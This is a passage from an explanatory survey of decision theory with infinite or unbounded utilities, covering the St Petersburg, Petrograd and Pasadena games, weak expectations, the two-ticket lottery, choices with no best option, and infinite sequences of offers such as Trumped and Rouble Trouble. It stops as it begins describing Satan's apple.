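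Paying is preferred in the limit to refusing, because the stopped game is worth more than the fee whenever the cut-off in tosses is greater than the fee in units. Paying is the better choice under both treatments of infinity, but the justifications differ. The argument from stopped games depends on choosing a long enough game after the fee is fixed, because no single stopped game is worth every fee. For example, a game of at most 30 tosses is worth only 30 units, even though its top prize is about 1.07 billion units.

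Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the full game is a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. If the bank holds 2^30 units and pays out everything whenever the first heads comes after toss 30, the game has an expected value of 31 units. Peterson replies that the bank needs no infinite fund, only a credible promise to raise whatever finite sum it owes. Hájek and Michael Smithson add that any positive probability that the bank will keep this promise, however small, makes the expected utility infinite again, by the same arithmetic that gave Pascal's hamburger an infinite value.

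The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off based on probability instead of funds. He noted that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within a day, which was about 1 in 10,000 according to the mortality tables of the time, and concluded that people may ignore any chance this small. In the St Petersburg game this leaves the first 13 results, and the game is worth 13. But although each result that Buffon discards is negligible by his rule, together they have a probability of 1 in 8,192, which is above his threshold.

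James M. Joyce, a decision theorist, also objects that if the game is worth ∞, the player prefers it to every result it could have, despite wanting it only for its results. Peterson replies that if infinity is merely potential, nobody can pay an infinite fee, so nobody pays more than every possible prize. But whatever the player wins, even a billion units, the argument from stopped games still implies that the player should give it back in exchange for another game. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs conclude from such considerations that the gamble has no fair value.

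### Comparing games with infinite expectations

The treatments differ when an agent has to choose between two such games. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game uses the same coin as the St Petersburg game but pays one unit more in every case (3, 5, 9, 17 and so on), so it is plainly better. But on the extended real line both games have an expected utility of ∞, so an agent who compares expected utilities will be indifferent between them.

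Suppose that both games stop after the same number of tosses and pay nothing if no heads has appeared. The extra unit then adds 1 multiplied by the chance of getting heads in time:

| Tosses allowed | St Petersburg | Petrograd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | about 5.97 | about 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | about 10.999 | about 0.999 |
| N | N | N + 1 − 1/2^N | 1 − 1/2^N |
| No limit | ∞ | ∞ | undefined |

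The difference tends to 1, as one would expect. This result depends on stopping both games at the same toss. If the Petrograd game stopped after N tosses and the St Petersburg game after N + 2, the St Petersburg game would be worth slightly over 1 unit more. Since the same coin tosses decide both games, there is no reason to allow one more tosses than the other.

One could rank these two games by dominance, without any cut-off. But dominance cannot rank the St Petersburg game against the "Petrogradskij" game, which Peterson's encyclopedia entry describes. This game is the same as the Petrograd game, except that it pays one unit less than the St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on toss 100. It is still almost certain to pay more than the St Petersburg game.

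Colyvan's relative expected utility theory handles this case. Instead of calculating each option's expected utility and then comparing the totals, one subtracts the payoffs state by state and takes the expectation of the differences:

REU(A, B) = Σ p(s) × (U(A, s) − U(B, s)),

where s runs over the states, p(s) is the probability of a state, and U(A, s) is the utility of option A in that state. A is better than B if the result is positive. For Petrograd against St Petersburg, every difference is 1, so the result is 1. For Petrogradskij it is 1 − 1/2^99, because the difference on toss 100 falls from 1 to −1.

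In *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) explain that saying X is worth n units more than Y means that X is exactly as good as a version of Y with n units added to every payoff. The results therefore don't claim that one infinity is slightly larger than another, and they don't require adding a finite number to infinity. In their example, a game pays 1.8 instead of 2 on the first toss and one unit more than the St Petersburg game on every later toss. The relative expectation is 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/2 × 1 = 0.4, so it would be reasonable to pay up to 0.4 units to swap the St Petersburg game for this one.

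Subtracting payoffs state by state requires both games to depend on the same states. If the Petrograd game uses its own coin, it sometimes pays far more than the St Petersburg game and sometimes far less. The possible gains and losses then both have infinite expectations, so the relative expectation is undefined. If each game is stopped after N tosses, the Petrograd game's expected value is still higher by 1 − 1/2^N.

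Stopping both games after the same number of tosses also allows a ranking of the St Petersburg game against Peterson's Moscow game, which has the same prizes but uses a biased coin that lands heads only 40 per cent of the time. The bias favours the player, because long runs of tails lead to large prizes. Stopped after N tosses, the Moscow game is worth 4 × (1.2^N − 1). For N up to 3 this is less than the St Petersburg game is worth, because the Moscow game more often reaches the cut-off without a prize. At N = 4 the Moscow game is worth about 4.29 and the St Petersburg game 4, and the difference then grows without bound as N increases.

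Peterson designed another pair of games on which relative expectations fail even though both use the same coin. The Leningrad game pays what the St Petersburg game pays, but if the first heads comes on toss 3, the player also gets a free St Petersburg game as a bonus. In the Leningradskij game, the player gets the bonus if the first heads comes on toss 2. The Leningradskij game looks better because its bonus has a probability of 1/4, and the Leningrad bonus has a probability of only 1/8. But the bonus is worth ∞, so the relative expectation is

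1/4 × ∞ − 1/8 × ∞ = ∞ − ∞,

which is undefined. Treating each toss of the bonus game as part of the state doesn't help, because the differences still include positive terms with an infinite total and negative terms with an infinite total.

If the bonus game stops after N tosses, it is worth N wherever it appears. The Leningradskij game is then better by N/4 − N/8 = N/8, so it is preferred in the limit. The ranking stays the same if the cut-off applies to all the tosses, including those before the bonus game. The Leningrad player then gets a shorter bonus game, having used one more toss before it begins, and with N tosses altogether the difference is (N − 2)/4 − (N − 3)/8 = (N − 1)/8. The ranking would reverse only if the Leningrad bonus ran more than twice as long as the other one, and nothing in the description of the games supports that.

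Colyvan's theory subtracts before adding, which is enough for the Petrograd game. It fails here because it gives the bonus its final value before subtracting, which puts completed infinities into the differences. Jaynes's rule would assign that final value last.

### The Pasadena game

In all the games so far the payoffs are positive, so the order in which one adds up their contributions makes no difference. Nover and Hájek introduced a game without this feature in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In the Pasadena game, a fair coin again decides the payoff by the number of the toss, n, on which it first lands heads. If n is odd, the player wins 2^n/n units. If n is even, the player has to pay 2^n/n units. The first few payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and 32/5. Multiplied by their probabilities, they give the series

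1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which, as noted earlier, adds up to ln 2, about 0.69.

Now take two penalties after each reward:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ….

This list contains every term of the first series exactly once. Combining each reward with the penalty that follows it gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, then 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10. What remains is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, in which every term is half the corresponding term of the original series. The sum is therefore half of ln 2, about 0.35. Other arrangements give other values, and an agent who has to decide whether to play for a fee of 0.5 gets different advice from them:

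| Order of the terms | Sum | Play for a fee of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, then one penalty | about 0.69 | Yes |
| One reward, then two penalties | about 0.35 | No |
| Two rewards, then one penalty | about 1.04 | Yes |
| One reward, then four penalties | 0 | No |

The rewards and the penalties each have an infinite total, so the game has no expected utility in standard theory. This time, using the extended real line doesn't give it one either.

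Nover and Hájek use a story to argue that no order of the payoffs is privileged. The organisers write the payoff for each possible toss on a separate card, drop the cards, and pick them up in a different order. The cards still describe the same game, so the new order should not change its value. The Altadena game makes the Pasadena game's lack of a value harder to accept. It pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case and is obviously better, but neither game has an expected utility to compare. Relative expectations settle this comparison, since every difference is 1. They don't settle whether to play the Pasadena game or go home, because the differences are then just the Pasadena payoffs.

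Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, rejects the assumption behind the story of the cards. He holds that decision theory should be sensitive to order, and that its problem with the Pasadena game is that it gives conflicting answers rather than none. The order of the coin tosses suggests one order for the terms of the series. If the game is cut off after N tosses, its expected value is the sum of the first N terms in that order. These sums are about 0.65 after 10 tosses and 0.74 after 11, and they tend to ln 2. If the fee is 0.6, playing is better than refusing at every cut-off from N = 5 onwards.

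This is weaker support than stopped games gave in the St Petersburg case, where the full game dominated each stopped one, so the values of the stopped games set a minimum for the value of the full game. The results missing from a stopped Pasadena game include both enormous rewards and enormous penalties, so neither the full game nor the stopped one dominates the other. The cut-off also treats rewards and penalties alike. If the organisers honoured rewards up to toss 2N but collected penalties only up to toss N, the values would tend to 1.04. The dispute about the cards is the same as the one about Jaynes's array, where the answer depended on how quickly the rows grew compared with the columns. A toss limit is a natural and defensible choice, but the payoffs and probabilities do not require it.

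Baker's Alternating St Petersburg Game shows that choosing an order of summation does not always give a gamble an expected value. The game alternates rewards and penalties of the same sizes as the St Petersburg prizes, so successive tosses contribute 1 and −1 in turn to the sum. Added in the order of the tosses, these contributions give a running total that alternates forever between two values one unit apart. If the fee is between those values, playing is better at every other cut-off, so neither choice is preferred in the limit. If the fee is above both, refusing is preferred.

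### The average of many plays

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) offers a reason for choosing ln 2 that doesn't depend on the order of the cards. Someone who plays an ordinary gamble many times can expect the average payoff to come close to the gamble's expected utility. Easwaran uses two precise versions of this idea from probability theory to define two kinds of value. A gamble has the strong expectation v if, with probability 1, the average payoff converges to v as the number of plays grows. It has the weak expectation v if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average after n plays is within that margin of v tends to 1 as n grows.

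The definitions differ in where they take the limit. The strong one concerns an endless sequence of plays, while the weak one uses a probability calculated for a fixed, finite number of plays and only then lets that number grow, as Jaynes's rule requires. The two values are the same for many gambles, but the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 (about 0.69) and no strong expectation. If play never stops, the average payoff will, with probability 1, eventually rise above any given number and eventually fall below any given number. After any particular large number of plays, though, the average is very likely to be near ln 2.

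Vallentyne and Lauwers give a two-part test for when a finite weak expectation exists. First, x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in absolute value must tend to 0 as x grows. Second, the expected utility with all such payoffs set to zero must tend to a finite number, which is the weak expectation. In the Pasadena game, the chance of a payoff larger than 2^n/n in absolute value is 1/2^n, and their product is 1/n, which tends to 0. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of a payoff larger than 2^n is also 1/2^n, but the product is always 1, so the game fails the test. Because the test takes payoffs in order of absolute value, the result does not depend on the order in which they are listed.

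Easwaran argues for using this value by considering repeated play. If you commit in advance to a large enough number of games, you will almost certainly end up behind if each costs slightly more than ln 2, and ahead if each costs slightly less. He infers that ln 2 should guide a single play too. The argument requires advance commitment because a player who may stop at any time can almost certainly reach any profit, whatever the fixed fee, by waiting for one of the average's upward swings.

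Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, doubts that the claim about many plays carries over to a single play, and argues from a modified Pasadena game that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object even to the claim about many plays. They argue that an average almost certain to be near ln 2 determines the gamble's value only if we may ignore the small chance that the average is somewhere else. But if we may ignore small chances, we could equally well ignore the very worst averages, which would leave a gamble of infinite value, or the very best, which would leave one of negative infinite value. Ignoring both ends evenly gives ln 2, but on their view that assumes the balance between rewards and penalties that was in question. They restore a role for the weak expectation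 only by assuming that utility is bounded.

Easwaran's mathematics survives their objection, but its significance changes. Weak expectations identify a cut-off that depends only on the payoffs and their probabilities, which the order of the tosses could not do. They don't show that an agent must value the gamble by that cut-off, and they don't exist for every gamble. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, the nth result has probability 1/(n × (n + 1)) and a payoff of n + 1, alternately won and lost. The contributions are again 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, but the chance of a win or loss larger than n + 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the product in the test is always 1 and the game has no weak expectation.

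In *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* (2013), Peterson shows that the total value an act produces can depend on the order in which its parts are added, even when the agent knows exactly what will happen. Suppose an act creates an infinite population in which person number j has a utility of 1/j if j is odd and −1/j if j is even. Numbering the same people differently can change the total. Weak expectations do not apply because there is no gamble to repeat.

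Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Easwaran's idea with Colyvan's by taking the weak expectation of the differences between two games. A game that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff on each toss is worth ∞, as is the plain St Petersburg game. The differences between their payoffs form a Pasadena game, so the combined game is better by ln 2. For gambles whose stopped values keep moving between two bounds, Vallentyne and Lauwers use an interval of values. A game whose stopped values keep ranging between 0 and 1 may be worth anything in that range, but it is better than a certain loss of one unit.

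Hájek and Smithson argue that agents can't simply decline to think about these games. Someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food may have to allow a minute chance that either dinner will lead to a Pasadena game, and then neither dinner has an expected utility. A toss limit removes this difficulty, because a one in a billion chance of the Pasadena game then adds less than a billionth of a unit. It helps less with the St Petersburg game. If the probability of playing that game is higher by one billionth with pizza, a limit of N tosses gives pizza an extra N billionths of a unit, which outweighs any preference about food when N is large enough.

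### Two tickets

A toss limit gives the Pasadena game a stable value because each new toss changes the total by less than the one before. But in a case that John Broome described in 1995, the part beyond the cut-off matters more as the cut-off rises. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present it as a lottery with two tickets, A and B. One ticket is always worth twice as much as the other. The smaller value is 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/16, 4 with probability 9/64, and so on, with each probability three quarters of the one before. A fair coin decides which ticket gets the larger value.

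Suppose you own ticket A and learn that it is worth 8. Ticket B is then worth either 4 or 16. The pair 4 and 8 was more likely than the pair 8 and 16, in the ratio 4 to 3, so B is worth 4 with probability 4/7 and 16 with probability 3/7. B is therefore worth 64/7 on average, about 9.14, and switching gains about 1.14 on average. For any value of A above 1, the average gain from switching is one seventh of that value. If A is worth 1, B is certainly worth 2.

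Whatever A is worth, switching is therefore favourable even after a fee of 0.01, so it seems you should pay the fee without looking at the ticket. But the two tickets are exactly alike before the draw, so by the same reasoning you should then pay another 0.01 to switch back. You would then hold ticket A again and have lost 0.02.

Now suppose there is a top prize. The organisers cancel the lottery, leaving both tickets worthless, whenever a ticket would be worth more than 2^N. With a top prize of 8, the average effect of switching is as follows, leaving out the fee:

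| Value of A | Probability | Average gain from switching | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 4/32 |
| 2 | 7/32 | 2/7 | 2/32 |
| 4 | 21/128 | 4/7 | 3/32 |
| 8 | 9/128 | −4 | −9/32 |

Whoever holds the top prize can only lose by switching, and this loss exactly cancels all the gains below it. In general, the loss at the top contributes

(1/8) × (3/4)^(N−1) × 2^(N−1) = (1/8) × (3/2)^(N−1),

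and the gains from all the smaller values add up to the same amount. Switching without looking is worth exactly nothing at every cut-off, and after the fee it is worse than keeping the ticket.

One might hope to ignore the top prize once it becomes improbable enough. Its probability does tend to 0, but the amount at stake grows faster:

| Top prize | Probability that A is the top prize | Loss from switching | Expected loss |
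|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 0.070 | 4 | about 0.28 |
| 1,024 | about 0.0094 | 512 | about 4.8 |
| 1,048,576 | about 0.00053 | 524,288 | about 277 |

The infinite lottery has no top prize, so the calculation has no row where the loss from switching cancels the gains. Every remaining row favours switching. Someone who starts with the infinite lottery leaves out a loss that grows without bound as the finite lotteries get larger.

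The infinite version gives three answers, depending on how one groups the terms. Summing B minus A for each value of A gives plus infinity. Grouping the terms by the value of B gives minus infinity, since A has the higher expectation given any value of B. Grouping them by pairs gives 0, because A is as likely to be the larger ticket as the smaller. Colyvan's relative expectation is therefore undefined. Easwaran's test fails as well, because the probability of a large difference between the tickets shrinks too slowly.

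Switching after looking can still be favourable when there is a top prize. If the ticket is worth 8, switching gains 8/7 on average at every top prize above 8, so it is preferred in the limit. Switching is likewise preferred in the limit for every other value. But larger values require a higher top prize, and no top prize makes switching favourable for all values at once. So even though switching is favourable for each value when the top prize is high enough, a policy of switching regardless of the value need not be favourable at any top prize.

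Arntzenius and colleagues turn this into a game for two friends who share their winnings. One friend learns what A is worth and may pay 0.01 to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The other learns what B is worth and may pay 0.01 to receive the value of A minus the value of B. In the infinite lottery, each sees a favourable offer, so both pay, and together they are certain to lose 0.02. If the lottery has a top prize, a friend who sees it will refuse, and the other friend's trade then wins the pair half of that prize. With a top prize of 1,048,576, this happens only about once in 950 lotteries, but the pair's expected gain is still about 554 units. The same policy has a positive expected gain in every finite lottery with a top prize at least this large, and the gain grows with the top prize.

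A single player who must choose a policy before looking can gain by setting a threshold and switching only when the ticket is worth no more than that. If the top prize is above the threshold, the average gain before fees is about 0.28 for a threshold of 4, about 4.8 for 512, and about 277 for 524,288. Raising the threshold always improves the policy once the top prize is high enough, but switching every time gains nothing on average at any cut-off.

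## Choosing when every option can be beaten

In the two-ticket lottery without a top prize, a player can always gain more by raising the threshold for switching, so no threshold is best. The same problem can arise in a single choice that involves no chance.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, gives two examples. In the first, an immortal agent names any natural number to a powerful being and receives that much utility. The being also compensates the agent for the time and effort of naming the number, so choosing a longer one is no disadvantage. Whatever number the agent names, the next one would have given more utility.

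In the second example, the agent names any real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r units. The difficulty is that the available values have no maximum, since naming r/2 always beats naming r. As with the options worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, this doesn't depend on unbounded utility, because every option is worth less than 1. Having infinitely many options isn't enough to cause the difficulty either. If the agent could also name 0, there would still be infinitely many options, but naming 0 would be best.

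The philosopher John Pollock gave a third example in 1983. His EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), and he asks when we should drink it. The puzzle arises no matter how fast or slowly the wine improves. Suppose that opening the bottle on day n is worth n/(n + 1) units, which is 1/2 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Opening it on any given day is then worse than opening it the next day.

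### How close an agent can come

With a cut-off, each problem has a solution. If the agent may name only numbers up to N, the best choice is N, and if the bottle must be open by day N, the best day is day N. But that option stops being best as soon as the cut-off rises. Day 10 is better than day 9 at every cut-off from 10 onwards, so the limit treatment ranks it higher. In the same way, every later day ranks above every earlier one, so no day is best.

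If the supremum is finite, an agent can still use it to choose. The wine's values have supremum 1, so an owner willing to give up at most 0.001 units can open the bottle on day 999 or any later day. Likewise, an agent who names an r of 0.001 or less gives up at most 0.001. These choices are not optimal, but the agent knows that no other choice could have been much better.

If the values have no upper bound, no choice comes close in this sense. An agent who names a trillion gives up 9 trillion units by not naming ten trillion, and far more by not naming some much larger number. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. If a longer life is always better but its utility is bounded, they suggest the vague guideline "pick a large number". If utility rises in proportion to the length of life, they think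 even this advice is unavailable unless someone sets an arbitrary threshold for what counts as large.

One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that his two examples are the same problem, because relabelling the options and rescaling the utilities turns one into the other. The options do have the same order, since naming n in the first problem corresponds to naming 1/n in the second, and a higher n is better in both. But as the umbrella example showed, the order alone doesn't determine which gambles an agent should accept. Suppose the agent can either have the prize for naming 10 or toss a fair coin for the prize for naming 1 or 1,000. In the first problem, the toss has an expected utility of 500.5 and the certain prize has a utility of 10. In the second, the figures are about 0.5 for the toss and 0.9 for the certain prize. Rescaling the utilities would therefore change which of the two the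 agent prefers.

### Adding an option at infinity

An agent who treats infinity as a completed value can say that the numbers in Armstrong's first example have the supremum ∞. This doesn't help, because the agent may name only finite numbers, so ∞ is still not an option even when the scale that measures outcomes includes it. The second example has an obvious candidate for a final option, r = 0, but the rules exclude it.

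Waiting past every finite day to open the wine means never opening it, which is worth nothing. *The Number Choosing Game*, a post by the pseudonymous writer casebash (2016) on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a similar option in a game where a player says any number below 100 and receives that much utility. The player does better with 99.9 than with 99, and better still with 99.99, but a player who never stops adding nines receives nothing.

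Gambles can have the same structure. In another game from *The Number Choosing Game*, a player starts with 100 units and decides how many times to flip a coin. Each heads triples the player's holdings, and a single tails reduces them to zero. A plan to flip n times has an expected utility of 100 × 1.5^n, so adding a flip always raises the expected utility. But a player who commits to flipping forever will end up with nothing with probability 1.

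| Choice | Value | Supremum | Option at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a natural number n | n | ∞ | Name infinity (forbidden) |
| Name a real number r above 0 | 1 − r | 1 | Name 0 (forbidden) |
| Open the wine on day n | n/(n + 1) | 1 | Never open it (worth 0) |
| Flip the coin n times | 100 × 1.5^n | ∞ | Flip forever (worth 0) |

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity". A sequence of choices, each of which seems reasonable, converges to a "limit choice" that is worth much less than the limit of their values. For the wine, the values tend to 1 and the limit choice is worth 0. Someone who concludes that waiting forever is best because waiting longer is always better has assumed that the limit of the values equals the value of the limit choice.

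Cut-offs avoid this mistake. If the owner has N days to open the bottle, never opening it is worth 0 for every N, whereas opening it on day 1, the worst day, is worth 1/2. In the limit, therefore, opening the bottle on any day ranks above never opening it.

### Better choices without a best one

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. They propose ranking choices as more or less rational instead. Someone who asks God for two years of life acts better than someone who asks for one, and someone who asks for three acts better still. The limit treatment gives this same ranking.

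A ranking doesn't explain why an agent would settle on one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this puzzle is familiar from Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real ass would go to one of them rather than starve. The comparison explains how an agent can choose without a decisive reason, but it is imperfect because an agent who names a number could always have done better, while the ass can't do better than the bale it picks.

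Casebash draws the stronger conclusion that no agent in the number-naming game is perfectly rational, if perfect rationality means maximising utility. On that definition, anyone who names x is less rational than someone who names x + 1 and otherwise behaves the same. Casebash restricts the claim to an imaginary world where naming a number has no downside, and grants that in our universe a speaker with a finite life can find the best balance between the gain from naming a larger number and the risk of dying before finishing it.

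Several readers accepted the mathematics but rejected the definition. One commenter, gjm, answered that one act can be more rational than another even if no act is most rational, so rationality need not mean taking the optimal action. Another, Vaniver, compared the game with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. Some linear programming problems have a best solution, some have no solution that satisfies the constraints, and some let the quantity grow without bound. A competent solver reports which kind of problem it is and moves on. But a third commenter pointed out that an agent in the game still has to name a number after recognising that no number is best.

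The disagreement is partly verbal, since everyone involved agrees that a set without a maximum has no maximiser. It matters more if someone says that a perfectly rational agent may name any number. In a follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash objects that an agent who could choose only between 999 and a million units would be irrational to take 999. It would be strange if adding better options made 999 a perfectly rational choice. Or suppose that the agent loses a million units before the game starts. An agent who then names 1 accepts a terrible outcome that any seven-digit number would have prevented. These examples count against treating all numbers as equally acceptable, but not against the ranking, which places 999 below a million whatever other options there are.

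The follow-up also describes strange trades by agents with different rules. An agent who always names the same number X should refuse to pay more than X to play, even though naming a larger number would make any entry fee worthwhile. A second agent pays whatever price P the seller asks and then names X + P, so it always ends up X units ahead. A trader could repeatedly buy this agent's place in the game for X + P + 1 units and sell it back for X + P + 1 billion. Each time, the agent names a higher number to cover its costs. The right to name a number, like a place in the St Petersburg game, is worth more than any finite fee.

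### Choosing an option that is good enough

If no option is best, an agent might look for one that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. This suits problems with a finite supremum, because the range of possible values provides a scale. The wine's owner can decide in advance to secure 99.9 per cent of what the wine could be worth, and day 999 meets that standard. The natural numbers have no finite supremum to take a percentage of. Casebash argues that no objective standard separates a reasonably large number from one that is too small, and that the agent can't set a standard by declaring that a million units is all it wants. Utility already measures everything the agent wants, so an agent who could benefit from a million and one units wants them.

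The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem for an agent who can keep postponing the production of something valuable. If producing n units now is good enough, then so is waiting, since the agent could produce more later. The owner of the wine may therefore open it on day 999, but may also wait until day 1,000, and may wait again on every later day. The owner could follow the standard every day and never taste the wine. The encyclopedia suggests that the only way out is probably to evaluate rules or strategies instead of separate acts. "Open the bottle on day 999" is then a satisfactory strategy, provided the owner can keep to it, while "always wait another day" is not.

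Pollock later argued that real agents face choices with no best option all the time. His example, which *Against Optimality* applies to the design of planning systems, is an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is slightly better. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Since an agent can nearly always add another useful step to a plan, nearly every plan has a better competitor. A rule that allowed only unbeaten plans would leave the robot with nothing to do, which Pollock considers absurd.

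A plan for the robot's whole existence couldn't be extended in this way, but no realistic agent could find the best one. Even an agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock therefore proposes that agents merge their adopted plans into a "master plan" and change it whenever doing so raises its expected value. In his list of *Publications* (2013), he describes this kind of decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target.

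This works for the robot because it delivers documents and recharges its battery while it keeps improving its plans. It does not work in Pollock's own wine example, because planning to open the bottle tomorrow is always better than planning to open it today, and the owner gets nothing until the improvements stop.

### What a physical agent can do

Armstrong tries to restore a best choice by considering how the agent arrives at a number instead of the numbers themselves. He develops the argument about a deal that God renews every day, but it also applies to naming a number. Any number an agent names results from physical processes in that agent, whether deterministic or partly random. The agent's immediate decision is therefore how to spend, say, the next hour. It could name a number straight away, adopt a rule for generating one, think more about the problem, or do something unrelated. It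 can consider only finitely many options in an hour. Each has an expected utility that depends on what the agent would do afterward, and a finite list of expected utilities has a maximum.

An agent whose options include "think for another hour" should choose that option only if it expects to stop eventually and name a larger number as a result. If it expects to keep choosing it forever, it must value it at whatever never naming a number is worth.

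The same reasoning applies to complete policies. One of the policies that an agent of a given complexity could carry out produces the largest number. Armstrong relates this to the Busy Beaver numbers from the theory of computation. The Busy Beaver number for simple idealised computers of a given size is the most steps that any of them can run and still stop. For the standard two-symbol machines, it is 107 with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. No program can calculate the number for every size, so the agent may have a best policy but no reliable way to find it. Armstrong suggests falling back on a fast-growing function that the agent can compute, or more simply on the largest number it can compute and store.

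The Busy Beaver bound assumes that the machine has unlimited paper to work on. A deterministic agent with only b bits of memory and no paper can be in at most 2^b states. If it tries to count the days, it must return to an earlier state within 2^b days, and it then repeats the same cycle forever.

In effect, Armstrong proposes a cut-off set by the agent's own abilities. For a fixed agent, this gives a definite best number, but that number grows without bound as the agent's capacity grows. He accepts that some agents will do better than others through luck or greater resources, and that a being with unlimited computing power would still have no best choice. One commenter complained that appealing to limits on storage avoids the real problem. That is true if the problem concerns an ideal agent, but an agent with limited storage still has to decide what to do.

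### A coin that names the number

A more technical objection in the comments concerns a rule that needs hardly any computing power. The agent writes down a 1 and tosses a fair coin, adding a 0 for each heads and handing over the number at the first tails. The expected utility is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 10 + 1/8 × 100 + …,

in which every term is five times the one before, so the sum is infinite. If the rule already has infinite expected utility, an agent that compares expectations has no reason to search for enormous numbers. As with Pascal's hamburger, it may have no reason to do anything, because even an idle agent has some chance that the being will one day use this rule to hand out a reward.

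Armstrong was unsure whether a limited agent could carry out the rule. With probability 1 the coin eventually lands tails, but no fixed amount of paper is certain to be enough. If the paper has room for only N zeros, and the agent hands over the number when the paper is full, the rule is worth (9 × 5^N − 1)/8. The agent could instead write zeros until it runs out of room:

| Room for zeros | Value of the coin rule | Value of filling the paper |
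|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,515.5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | about 11 million | 10 billion |

Filling the paper is better at every cut-off, so it is preferred in the limit. More generally, if there is a largest number the agent can name, no random mixture of the numbers it can name is worth more. The objection therefore doesn't affect Armstrong's argument when the agent's storage is fixed.

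But in the commenter's version, the being supplies more paper whenever the agent needs it. An agent that can follow only rules up to a certain length still has finitely many policies, but several of them now have infinite expected utility. Armstrong replies that these policies aren't equally good. Adding 1 to the number the coin produces is better in every case, as with the Petrograd and St Petersburg games, so the agent still has to look for the best rule it can follow. Armstrong proposes ranking such rules by the average difference between their results, but acknowledges that some pairs may remain incomparable.

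His conclusion must then be weaker. If the comparisons never run in a circle, a finite list must contain at least one policy that no other policy on the list beats. But that policy need not beat all the others, since it may be incomparable with some of them.

Randomising makes no difference when the agent receives 1 − r, because an average of values below 1 is also below 1. Armstrong advised readers who dislike comparing infinite expectations to concentrate on this case. His critic doubted that it corresponds to any real problem, so Armstrong suggested a machine that gets 1 unit if it makes a single paperclip and then switches itself off, and 0 otherwise. If the machine can never be certain that it has made the paperclip, another check could always make success a little more probable, but a machine that checks forever gets nothing. A machine that tolerates a one in a million chance of failure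 can switch itself off once its checks have made failure that unlikely.

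## Infinitely many choices made one after another

An agent who names a number makes one choice from an endless list. An agent can also face an endless series of small choices, each to accept or refuse an offer. Accepting may be the better option every time, yet an agent who accepts every offer can end up worse off than one who refuses them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe two cases. In one, "Trumped", Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. When the day in Hell ends, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. Someone who accepts n deals and then stops gets n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, so each extra deal adds the equivalent of one day in Heaven. Trump therefore accepts every deal and never leaves Hell.

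In "Rouble Trouble", Trump pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for a series of cash gifts. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten, and he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he still has, which is number 2. The next gift comes at 12:45, and infinitely many more follow at ever shorter intervals before 1:00. He gains nine roubles each time, so he has 9n roubles after n gifts. At 1:00 he has none, because for every number k he burned rouble k at the kth gift.

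The size of the pile before 1:00 does not determine how many roubles are left at 1:00. If Trump burned the highest-numbered rouble in each new batch instead, he would also have 9n roubles after n gifts. But at 1:00 he would still have infinitely many roubles, numbered 1 to 9, 11 to 19, and so on.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Trump's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The first ten roubles look like a gain of nine. But if he is going to accept infinitely many later offers on the same terms, he will have nothing at 1:00 whether or not he accepts the first.

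In "Trumped", the best plan under the limit treatment depends on whether we cut off the offers or the days. If God makes only N offers, accepting all of them is best and leaves Trump N days ahead. If God never stops making offers and we count only the first N days, accepting every offer gives N days in Hell, the worst possible result. Any plan that stops after a fixed number of deals is better once N exceeds that number. Limiting the days counted is the better method here because it keeps the endless series of offers in the problem.

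### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues then give a harder puzzle, in which the agent does consider the other offers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. There is no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

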